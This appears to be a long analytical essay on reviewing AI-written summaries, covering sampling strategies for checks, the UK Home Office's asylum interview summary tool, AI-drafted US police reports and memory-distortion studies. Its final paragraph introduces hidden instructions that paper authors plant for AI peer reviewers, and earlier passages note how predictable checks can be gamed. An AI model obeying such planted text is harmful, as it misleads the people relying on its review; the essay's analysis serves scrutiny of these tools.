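Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes to approve 30 summaries, and properly checking one against its source takes 20 minutes. The reviewer can choose three to check, but the other 27 go through unchecked. Checking those 27 would take another nine hours.

Suppose six of the 30 summaries are slanted badly enough to reverse the decision, and a check always reveals this. A wrong decision would cost £100,000 in three of the 30 cases and £5,000 in each of the other 27. Slant is equally likely in both groups, so the expected loss without checks is 20% of £435,000, or £87,000.

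| How the reviewer picks three | Slanted summaries found, on average | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6 | £8,700 |
| By stakes | 0.6 | £60,000 |
| By suspicion, if it doubles the chance of slant | 1.2 | £17,400 |
| By suspicion, if it is no better than chance | 0.6 | £8,700 |

Choosing summaries to check at random protects poorly against slant. There is a 50% chance that none of the three is slanted, and if a check reveals slant only half the time, the chance of finding nothing rises to 73%. But only random checks give a fair estimate of how often the tool's summaries are slanted, though three are far too few for a useful one. Lawyers who sample documents have had to work out this problem precisely. Random choice also prevents people who write or supply the documents from predicting which ones the reviewer will choose.

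Choosing which summaries to check by their stakes catches the slanted ones that matter most, though it finds no more slanted summaries overall than choosing at random. It avoids almost seven times as much loss here because the stakes are so uneven. If all 30 decisions mattered equally, it would have no advantage. It is also predictable, so someone who wants to manipulate a summary can pick a case just below the level that attracts a check, and the losses from these smaller cases may add up.

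Suspicion is useful when the summary contains a clue, such as a total that does not add up or a complaint with no reply from the other side. Covert slant leaves no such clue, so a suspicious reviewer may focus on clumsily written summaries and approve a smooth, one-sided one. Suspicion can still help when it comes from outside the summary, such as from knowing that the source had footnotes the tool does not read.

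A reviewer who faces a similar batch every week could use two checks for the largest decisions and one for a random summary. In this example, that would avoid a little over £40,000 of expected loss each week. After a year, the reviewer would also have about 50 random checks for estimating how often the tool goes wrong.

Reviewers could also do shorter checks. Suppose that each source is a 40-page report and each slanted summary omits eight objections, all on different pages. A reviewer can read about ten pages in twenty minutes, and ten random pages have a 92% chance of including at least one missing objection. Five pages take ten minutes and have a 69% chance. Six short checks of randomly chosen summaries would therefore find a missing objection in 0.83 slanted summaries on average, compared with 0.55 for three long ones. The advantage disappears if the slant consists of one omission from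 one page, because halving the reading then halves the chance of finding it. The reviewer would also need to keep some of the hour to examine what the short checks find, because balanced summaries omit things too.

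## Asylum interviews summarised for UK caseworkers

Since April 2026, UK asylum caseworkers, the civil servants who decide claims, have had an AI summary of the applicant's interview. Applicants use the interview to explain why they are afraid to return home, and the transcript is often the most important evidence in the file. It can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The ministry wanted the summaries to reduce caseworkers' mental load and help them learn a case, or return to one, more quickly.

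The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, produces a short document for the caseworker from the interview transcript. The Home Office does not show applicants this document or tell them that it exists. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The organisation wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and a second one that searches official information about applicants' home countries.

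The Home Office ran two trials of the summaries in 2024. It then planned to have the tool in full use by January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer by the minister Alex Norris (2026).

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office ran the pilot in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In the first eight weeks, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not. In a second eight-week period, the numbers were 45 and 15. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

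Caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary (23 / 0.32) and about 49 minutes with one.

Specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or lacking information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases were the remaining 91%, the specialists withdrew about 33 summaries.

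The withdrawals may have exaggerated the time saving. If long or confusing transcripts are more likely to produce bad summaries, the group with the tool lost some of its hardest cases, while the comparison group kept all of its own. If the withdrawn cases would have taken twice as long as the others, removing them would have cut the group's average by about 6 minutes even if the summaries saved no time.

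The most quoted figure after the 9% is that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is six of the 26 people who answered the survey. These users had doubts even though specialists had already removed the worst summaries. The Home Office discarded a second survey because only six of 45 people replied. Of the 26 in the first survey, 20 felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 felt it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported this last result as less than half of users thinking they got the "correct information", which is a much more serious complaint.

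The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for it, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. References would have made that search unnecessary, though they would not have revealed omissions.

### Did the summaries affect decisions?

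The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions, but the pilot tested only summaries that specialists had already approved. Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a small sample, so caseworkers now receive the kind of summary that specialists removed from the pilot. When an MP asked how the Home Office prevents this, Norris replied that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only an aid.

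The evidence on quality is also limited. Assessors scored a sample of decisions using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system, and a similar share was "sustained" in both groups. The Home Office did not publish the sample size or define "sustained". If "sustained" means satisfactory, the share was probably about half. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that 51% of routinely sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilot.

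With a true rate of 50% and a sample of 50 decisions from each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points in either direction:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.20.

Even if the assessors had scored all 429 decisions, the margin of error would have been 11 points, so a "similar" result could hide a considerable drop in quality.

Calibre's scores are not very reliable either. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%, and they could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists who do the scoring, but some units were not doing this.

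The Home Office adds that none of the reasons for the failed decisions concerned the tool. This is weak reassurance, because if a decision ignored a period of detention, an assessor would probably record that the caseworker had missed it and have little reason to check whether the summary had left it out.

To study over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed 11 users. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could. But users also described it as a refresher that told them the basis of the claim, and someone who learns about a claim from a summary may read the transcript with that version in mind. Caseworkers also cannot report being influenced by an omission they never noticed. A better test would give caseworkers the same transcript, randomly assign them either a complete summary or one that omits an important fact, and compare their decisions.

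The pilot also could not show whether the tool affected some groups of applicants more than others. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test all characteristics. A nationality that made up a tenth of the cases would have had about 33 applicants in one arm of the pilot and 10 in the other. If half of these applicants normally succeeded, the success rates in the two arms would have to differ by about 35 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

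Outsiders may not be able to fill these gaps. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots. The exemptions covered policy-making and information that others had provided in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### The 203 checks after the rollout

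Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports more recent figures from the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests. Specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout, of which 139 passed and 45 failed.

That leaves 19 summaries, and Illingworth does not say what happened to them. A likely explanation is that specialists flagged them without passing or failing them. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, and 56 had been through one. Only 45 had failed, so at least 11 of the 56 must have been sent for another reason. If all 19 were flagged, 64 summaries needed a second review and eight were still waiting. This fits the numbers, but the Home Office has not confirmed it, and some of the 11 could have passed before someone flagged them.

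The second review failed 30 of the 56. The failure rate therefore depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Summaries | Share of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% |
| Did not pass the first review | 64 | 32% |

The lowest figure is probably the fairest measure of confirmed failures, though it could rise to 19% if eight summaries were still waiting and all of them failed.

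The Electronic Immigration Network, an information service on immigration law, reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that Open Rights Group argues the 15% and 22% rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. But the pilot used a different test. In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. After the rollout, they applied a marking scheme with other criteria. The tool may have got worse, or the new scheme may be stricter in some respects and more lenient in others.

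Open Rights Group also calculates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The group assumes about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the Home Office's average monthly caseload. That total looks too high, because Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for an initial decision by November 2025. The Home Office has not disclosed the actual number of summaries.

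A random sample of 203 summaries would give an estimate within about six percentage points of the true failure rate, however many the tool had produced. But checking so few does little to protect applicants. If the tool had produced only 20,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received about 3,000 unfit summaries, and specialists would have caught about 30 of them.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Specialists who were looking for faults confirmed 30 in a sample of 203. Illingworth warns that people under-report through voluntary channels, so the seven reports do not show how many faults caseworkers noticed. Some may have spotted a mistake and carried on with the transcript. But if the specialists' sample is even roughly typical, caseworkers either missed most of the faults or did not report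 them.

### An omission that passes the check

Specialists score each summary on five criteria, but only two of them can make it fail. According to a Home Office reply from September 2026 that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting an overview of the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the transcript. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, does not make the summary fail.

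Suppose an Iranian applicant says early in his interview that police arrested him in 2022, and later that it was 2023. When the caseworker asks about this, he explains that he remembers the arrest by the Iranian calendar, as in the winter of 1401, which ran from December 2022 to March 2023. The summary covers his political activities and the arrest, and adds that he "gave two different years for it", but leaves out his explanation.

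Every statement in this summary is true, so it would score well for consistency. It would give a caseworker a useful overview of the claim. Its relevance score might be poor, but it would pass. The caseworker might conclude that the applicant had contradicted himself, which can seriously damage an asylum claim.

Under the rule, a specialist could still fail a summary that left out the arrest altogether, on the grounds that it is useless as an overview. The omissions most likely to pass are smaller ones that leave the outline of the claim intact, such as a missing explanation, qualification or second incident. These are also the hardest for a caseworker to notice.

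The rule is understandable if the summary only introduces the case, because an introduction can leave out a great deal. It is much harder to defend if caseworkers use the summary in place of part of the transcript.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

The government maintains that caseworkers do not rely on the summaries alone. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks include whether they considered every document. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers to navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If caseworkers follow the rule, a faulty summary should do limited harm, because they will read the applicant's explanation about the calendar in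 the transcript even if the summary omits it.

Illingworth replies that the pilot measured how long people spent reviewing transcripts. The tool therefore saves the 23 minutes of reading only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

This objection is serious but slightly overstated. People can read a long document faster when they already know what it is about. A caseworker may also read the full transcript once and later use the summary instead of rereading it. Some caseworkers will remember the interview. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said that their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim.

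The times do not show whether caseworkers using the tool read the whole transcript. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 17,000 words in the 72 minutes taken without the tool and 12,000 in the 49 minutes taken with it. Both are plausible lengths for an interview transcript, so caseworkers with the tool could have read everything a little faster or skipped a third of it. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages of the transcript caseworkers open and for how long. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion from Open Rights Group, is not satisfied that adequate technical checks of this kind exist.

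Even a caseworker who reads everything may not check the summary against the transcript. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by critics of the tool, points out that nobody requires caseworkers to do this. That is compatible with Norris's answer, since a caseworker can read both documents without comparing them. Someone who reads the summary in the morning and a 50-page transcript in the afternoon might never notice that the summary left out an explanation.

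Open Rights Group also questions whether the tool has made the system faster. According to EIN, the group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. These figures are a reason not to treat a saving of 23 minutes in a small pilot as proof of a faster system. The tool may still have saved time on each transcript, because staff numbers and priorities may have changed, and for most of the wait between interview and decision, presumably nobody is working on the case.

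### Targets, turnover and decision quality

Whether caseworkers read the whole transcript depends partly on how much time they have. Tuckett's inspection took place between June and December 2025, before the rollout, and only 6 of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used the summary tool. The tool therefore did not cause the problems that the inspectors found, but it was introduced into a workplace that already had them.

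In the survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised quantity of output, 2% said quality, and 11% said both. The Home Office had raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. Only 5% of caseworkers thought the productivity targets were at the right level. Managers maintained that the targets were achievable and that staff lacked skills.

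High staff turnover makes omissions in interview summaries more likely to go unnoticed, because more cases pass to caseworkers who did not conduct the interview. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, and leavers had typically spent about 11 months in the job.

The quality target was for 75% of decisions to be satisfactory, meaning they contained at most minor errors. In the year to October 2025, 54% met this standard by the inspectors' count. Another 40% contained more serious errors but probably had the right outcome, and 6% were in the worst category, which mostly means the outcome was probably wrong. The Home Office planned to call the middle group "correct decisions with errors". This would be framing in the sense used earlier, because adding that group to the satisfactory decisions would raise the reported success rate from 54% to 94% "correct"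 while the decisions stayed the same.

Caseworkers made mistakes in both grants and refusals. A Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence, so were likely to be incorrect. Of the refusals that the Home Office withdrew in 2024 after an internal review before the appeal, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. Neither group is typical of all decisions, but the results show that caseworkers were already missing or misjudging evidence without AI summaries. The Home Office accepted all of Tuckett's recommendations, including one to focus on quality as well as productivity, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*.

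Tuckett's report contains little about AI. It says the effectiveness and reliability of the policy search tool "were varied", a remark the inspectorate later cited to WIRED, but this does not refer to the summaries. The inspectors also found that staff had misused general assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. The inspectorate may later inspect the summary tool. According to Bot Mutiny, it has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's work, and the Home Office has promised updated evaluations.

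### Errors without a known direction

The Home Office's own checks found that some summaries contain errors or lack important information. No published evidence shows or rules out a slant for or against applicants. A count of failures is not enough to tell whether each fault would have helped or harmed the applicant.

A summary could plausibly be slanted for or against the applicant. Caseworkers judge credibility partly by how detailed and consistent an account is. Shortening an account removes detail, so an applicant who described a prison cell at length could seem vague. But an LLM may also smooth over contradictions, making a confused account seem coherent, which would help applicants with weak claims.

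The specialists' relevance scores would be a good starting point. For each important omission, a specialist could record whether the missing fact supported or weakened the claim. Most facts in a transcript probably support the claim, because the applicant does most of the talking. If 80% of them do, then 80% of the omissions from a tool that dropped facts at random would hurt applicants. Omissions would show slant only if the share that hurt applicants differed from the share of facts in the transcripts that support the claim.

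A paired test that changed the applicant's sex, like Rickman's test on care records, would be better at finding unequal treatment of men and women. Nationality and religion would be much harder to change, because they are often the reason for the claim. An account of fleeing Iran after converting to Christianity makes little sense if the applicant comes from a mostly Christian country.

### The legal dispute

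In the legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argue that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful. One of their arguments is that the law requires a caseworker to consider every fact that matters to the claim. The tool writes new text instead of pointing to passages in the transcript, so it may filter out some of those facts. A caseworker who relies on the summary at the expense of the transcript could therefore make an unlawful decision.

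This argument depends on whether caseworkers read the whole transcript. If they all do, as the government says they must, the summary has not deprived them of any evidence. The barristers therefore also rely on the Tameside duty, which requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act. They believe this means the Home Office must test the tool's accuracy, its effect on decisions and its potential for bias.

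According to the legal opinion covered in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, fairness also gives applicants the right to know about the tool and to receive the summary. The Home Office's practice is not to give applicants details of its processes or tools, and it did not change this when it introduced AI, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The disagreement is largely about what kind of document the summary is. There is less reason to disclose a private aid, like a caseworker's own notes, but the applicant has a strong interest in correcting a summary that shapes how the caseworker understands the claim. The opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation and not a court judgment, so the question remains open.

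### What applicants could reveal

Applicants know what they said in the interview and which parts matter most. They can already ask the Home Office to correct the interview record, as Illingworth notes, but they cannot correct a summary they never see.

If the Home Office sent the Iranian applicant his summary, he could reply that it omits his explanation of the two dates and give the number of the question he was answering. The caseworker could then confirm the omission in a minute, without comparing the rest of the summary with the transcript.

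Applicants could also point out faults that nobody would find by comparing the summary with the transcript, because the transcript itself can be wrong or incomplete. An interpreter may have mistranslated an answer, or the caseworker may have cut it short. Tuckett's inspectors found cases in which caseworkers asked applicants to limit their answers and did not properly explore important facts.

Their evidence would be one-sided, however, because applicants have every reason to report a missing explanation and none to report a missing contradiction. Many would need a translation of the summary or help from a lawyer, and those without help would probably find fewer mistakes. Others might object to every trivial omission, which would use up the time the tool is supposed to save. Applicants' corrections could therefore expose individual errors, but could not establish the direction of any slant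 unless specialists searched the same summaries for omissions that had helped the applicant.

The Home Office could run a small trial in which it sends 200 randomly chosen applicants their interview summaries before deciding their claims, offers translation, and checks each objection against the transcript. Specialists would mark the same summaries without seeing the objections. If applicants correctly identified important omissions in summaries that the specialists had passed, the Home Office would learn how much its marking scheme misses, and it could correct those summaries in time for the decisions.

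## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Unlike an asylum applicant, who never sees the AI summary of their interview, a US police officer who uses AI to draft a report can check the draft against their own memory of the incident. Police reports therefore show how well memory can expose a faulty summary.

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Taser stun guns and dominates the market for police body cameras. An officer selects a recording and the software transcribes its audio, according to a white paper by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024). An LLM then turns the transcript into a draft report. The model is a variant of ChatGPT that receives the dialogue but not the video, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. The draft contains bracketed placeholders where officers can add details.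 The officer edits the text and signs it as the official account. Some competing products instead work from facts the officer types in or from a spoken interview, and some analyse video, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

A draft based only on sound can be slanted even if every sentence is true. Suppose an officer holds a man against a car and shouts "stop resisting", while the man stands still and says nothing. The draft correctly states that the officer told the man to stop resisting, but most readers will conclude that he resisted. People who talk during an incident shape the transcript more than people who stay quiet, and officers know that the camera is recording. The tool's design makes this kind of slant possible, but how often it happens is unknown.

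Adding the video would help, but current systems make mistakes with video too. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four systems on 27 published recordings from British police cameras, 118 minutes in all. For the system that did best on most measures, 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Misattributing a statement such as "I hit him first" can matter a great deal. The recordings over-represent serious incidents and edited news footage, so the error rates may differ for routine police work.

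### The case for the tools

An Oklahoma City sergeant told reporters that he would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search with his police dog. Draft One produced a report in eight seconds, according to Fortune's *Cops are using AI to write reports* (2024). The sergeant said the report was completely accurate and better than anything he could have written. It included the colour of the suspects' car, a detail that another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing.

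The car is an example of what the tools can add when officers forget things. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points out that reports written without AI have omissions too, and suggests that using an automated tool could make people more alert to them. The fair comparison is between the AI's draft and what the officer would have written alone. The officer may have an interest in how the incident looks, while a transcript at least preserves other people's words.

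The evidence that the tools save time is weaker. Axon estimates from customer surveys that Draft One has saved about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*. That is about half an hour per report, or most of the time the sergeant would have spent writing. But Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial of a tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio, which found no change in the time officers took. The trial is better evidence, because survey respondents may remember that the draft took eight seconds but forget the time they spent editing it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that the police department in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it.

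Officers may save no time because they are correcting the drafts, so the lack of savings is not necessarily a bad result. In a London trial that Mustafa and Husain describe, officers made 48,281 recordings lasting 12,212 hours, an average of 15 minutes each. An officer who watches a recording of that length to check the draft uses up half of the half-hour saving that Axon's figures imply. As with the asylum summaries, the largest time savings may come from skipping the check.

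There is less evidence on quality than on time. Phoenix, Arizona, is running a pilot of Draft One until the end of 2026. According to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program*, the department will track overtime, response times, calls answered, arrests, camera use, case outcomes and time spent writing. None of these directly measures whether the reports are accurate or complete.

### What happens to the officer's memory

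TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* describes an AI-drafted police report that had an officer turning into a frog, because the microphone had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog*. Any reviewer would catch a mistake that absurd, but small, plausible mistakes are harder to catch, and reading them can change what the reader remembers.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno first examined what AI summaries of a video get wrong. They used two 25-second animated clips, identical except for a road sign. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and write at least 300 words. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20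 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central.

All 20 summaries describe the same scene, so the 95% failure rate is weak evidence about other videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small, older model. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that all of Gemini's summaries contained a critical inaccuracy, compared with 30% of ChatGPT's, though the two models omitted central details about equally often. The figures also don't measure the performance of Draft One, which uses sound. The summaries do show that a fluent, detailed account can omit the most important event in its source.

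An officer who saw the collision would notice that it was missing. The second part of the study tested a detail that is easier to get wrong. Participants watched one of the clips and read a ChatGPT summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. For half of them, the researchers had edited the summary to change a stop sign to a yield (give way) sign, or the reverse. Participants then had to say from memory which of the two signs they had seen in the video. The analysis included 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a false one.

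A simple model gives an idea of how many people followed the text. Suppose a share *r* of participants remembered the sign and ignored the summary, a share *f* gave whichever answer the summary contained, and a share *g* guessed, getting half right:

accurate summary: r + f + g/2 = 83.6%

false summary: r + g/2 = 44.8%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives f = 38.8%. Because the three shares add up to 100%, g is 32.8% and r is 28.4%. On these assumptions, about four in ten people repeated the summary and fewer than three in ten relied on their own memory. TecnoAndroid's statement that the summary implanted a false memory in more than half of the misled group is therefore too strong, because about 16 of the 55 percentage points of wrong answers would be wrong guesses. Some people who followed the summary may also have kept their original memory but trusted the text more, and an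 officer who did the same would still approve an inaccurate draft.

Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no significant difference. TecnoAndroid reports that among those who read the false version, 46.3% answered correctly when they believed an AI had written it and 43.4% when they believed a person had. A notice that AI wrote a report may warn a judge, but this result gives no reason to think the notice protects the officer's memory.

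Officers differ from these participants in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. They often read the draft soon after the incident, when their memory is fresh. In a 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns, described by SmarterArticles, misleading information impaired memory less when given immediately after the event than when given just before the memory test. Officers also know which details matter to a case. But a real incident is longer and more confusing than a 25-second clip, and officers can miss or forget parts of it. The Oklahoma City sergeant could not have corrected the colour of the car from memory, because he did not remember hearing it mentioned.

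### Looking for errors and watching the footage

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to protect readers. First, 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The false report significantly impaired memory and changed how people saw the incident, particularly if they identified strongly with the police. If that pattern holds for serving officers, they may be more vulnerable than the average participant.

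The two safeguards were actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. Spearing and colleagues describe both as "largely effective" in the published abstract. In an earlier conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, they called the protection "partial". Both descriptions can be accurate if the safeguards removed most, but not all, of the effect.

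The participants had only read about the incident before they saw the AI report, so the experiment does not show how well the safeguards protect the memory of someone who was there. Both studies also planted false statements. For omissions, watching the footage is more promising than checking the text for errors, because an officer who saw the man standing still against the car might notice that the draft had left this out.

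*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a serious error that footage exposed in Australia. A report drafted by Draft One included a claim that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the recording, the woman had said there were no threats. The police were testing the tool on a past case, so they had the recording and a reason to doubt the draft. An officer on an ordinary shift also has the recording, but may have several more reports to write and, after many good drafts, little reason to expect a bad one.

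Phoenix has tried to make officers pay attention to the drafts. City councilwoman Ann O'Brien told ABC15 that every draft contains a deliberate error, which the officer must find before signing. This should stop officers from approving a draft unread, but it doesn't make them open the recording unless only the recording can reveal the error. Officers may also stop looking once they have found the planted error, and the exercise doesn't draw their attention to omissions.

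### What later readers can still consult

The report soon reaches people who were not at the scene. According to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025), the report influences decisions about whether there are grounds for a charge, whether to detain someone before trial, which evidence to exclude and what plea to offer. These readers have different materials for checking the report, and the table shows what each typically has.

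| Reader | Recording | AI's first draft | Officer's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | Available | On the screen during editing | Fresh, but open to influence from the draft |
| Supervisor | Available, if there is time | Only if the department keeps it | Can ask the officer |
| Prosecutor | Available once the police share it | Only if the department keeps it | Can ask the officer |
| Judge at a first hearing | Often not in the paperwork | Rarely available | Only as the signed report gives it |
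| Defence lawyer | After disclosure | Only if someone kept and disclosed it | Can question the officer in court |

Body-camera footage may go unwatched even when people have access to it. Officers in the London trial reported that prosecutors and other investigators were often unable to view the footage. A researcher quoted by Princeton Engineering expects nobody to go through all of it except after extreme events. In most cases, therefore, people rely on the report instead of the recording, even while the recording still exists.

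The first draft has often disappeared. EFF concluded in July 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One so that nobody could meaningfully audit its use. Officers copied their edited text into the police records system, and the tool did not keep the original. A reader of the final report could not tell which sentences the AI had written and which the officer had added.

Until October 2025, Utah was the only state with rules on AI-written police reports, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. That month California passed Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a police report written with AI must include a disclosure that AI was used, the name of the program, and the officer's signature confirming that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it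 keeps the official report. It must also keep a record of who used the tool and which recordings the draft came from.

Under these rules, if the final report states that the man held against the car resisted, the first draft would show whether the AI or the officer added that claim. But neither text shows whether he did resist, and the law does not require departments to keep the recording for as long as the report. Separate California guidance recommends keeping recordings of arrests or the use of force for at least two years, and recordings with no value as evidence for at least 60 days. If a dispute arises after the department has deleted the recording, reviewers can use the draft to identify the officer's changes but not the AI's omissions.

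Outside California, some courts and prosecutors have also set limits. In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, could not weigh a trooper's AI-assisted statement, so he released a man suspected of drunk driving. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that a note at the end of the statement described every fact as based solely on the officer's account. The paperwork did not include that account, so Fenzel could not tell what the AI had contributed. In a second case, involving a Draft One report, he found grounds for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight for a similar reason.

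Fenzel did not identify any error or slant in either report. He knew that a source was missing only because of the disclosure, and he still had no way to check the text. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept any AI-assisted reports, according to DonanımHaber. They were concerned that the tools confused witnesses' names and added officers who had not been at the scene. A blanket refusal avoids those errors, but it also loses details such as the colour of the car.

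### When the seller's products appear in the report

The company that makes the drafting tool can also introduce slant. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, ACLU, August 2026) argues that these companies have an interest in how reports describe their other products. Axon, for example, sells Tasers, drones, cameras and licence-plate readers. A report that dwells on a Taser's role in an injury could harm Axon's business, and Axon controls the model and instructions that produce the draft.

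Stanley's evidence concerns the motive for leaving information out of police reports. Vigilant Solutions, which makes licence-plate readers, once gave police a training slideshow that recommended not mentioning the readers in reports where possible, to avoid teaching offenders how to defeat future investigations. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI tool for writing police reports. Stanley points out that Motorola could have its AI leave out the readers instead of asking officers to do so.

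Stanley's argument is about incentives. He doubts that any company is doing this yet, and there is no documented case. Companies also have reasons not to do it, because a leaked instruction could lose them police contracts and undermine prosecutions that relied on their reports. Stanley replies that Volkswagen took a comparable risk when it programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests. The comparison shows that a large company may accept such a risk, but not how likely a company is to accept it here.

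An officer would probably not notice the slant. Suppose a plate reader alerts the police to a stolen car, but the draft omits the alert and begins "I located the vehicle on Main Street". The sentence is true, and the officer may prefer a shorter account. The defence lawyer would not learn from the report that the stop depended on a machine that can misread a plate.

A department could run a paired test for this by taking transcripts in which an officer mentions a plate reader and making second versions in which a witness reports the plate instead. If the tool included the witness in 90% of drafts but the plate reader in only 70%, about 60 drafts of each kind would usually be enough to detect the gap. Swapping the seller's brand for a competitor's would be a poorer test, because a company that wants to keep plate readers out of reports may have the tool omit every brand.

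A gap would not prove intent, since a model might give more weight to a witness than to a machine. To establish intent, investigators would need the company's instructions to the model and a record of when they changed. California's law does not require companies to publish either.

In a real case, investigators could also use saved records to find out who made an omission. The tool dropped the plate reader if it appears in the transcript but not in the first draft, and the officer removed it, perhaps on advice like Vigilant's, if it appears in the first draft but not in the final report. Investigators could also run the same recordings through a competitor's tool. If only one company's drafts consistently left out the plate reader, investigators would have good reason to ask for that company's instructions.

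## Scientific papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A document's author can also slant the summary a reader gets from an AI, without access to the tool, by adding text meant for the model and not for people. The best-documented cases involve scientific papers. Journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field, called *peer reviewers*, to judge a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers are short of time and have an LLM read the paper, often against the rules. The resulting AI review usually contains a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a score, so most of the evidence here concerns an AI's verdicts as well as its summaries.

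### The papers found in 2025

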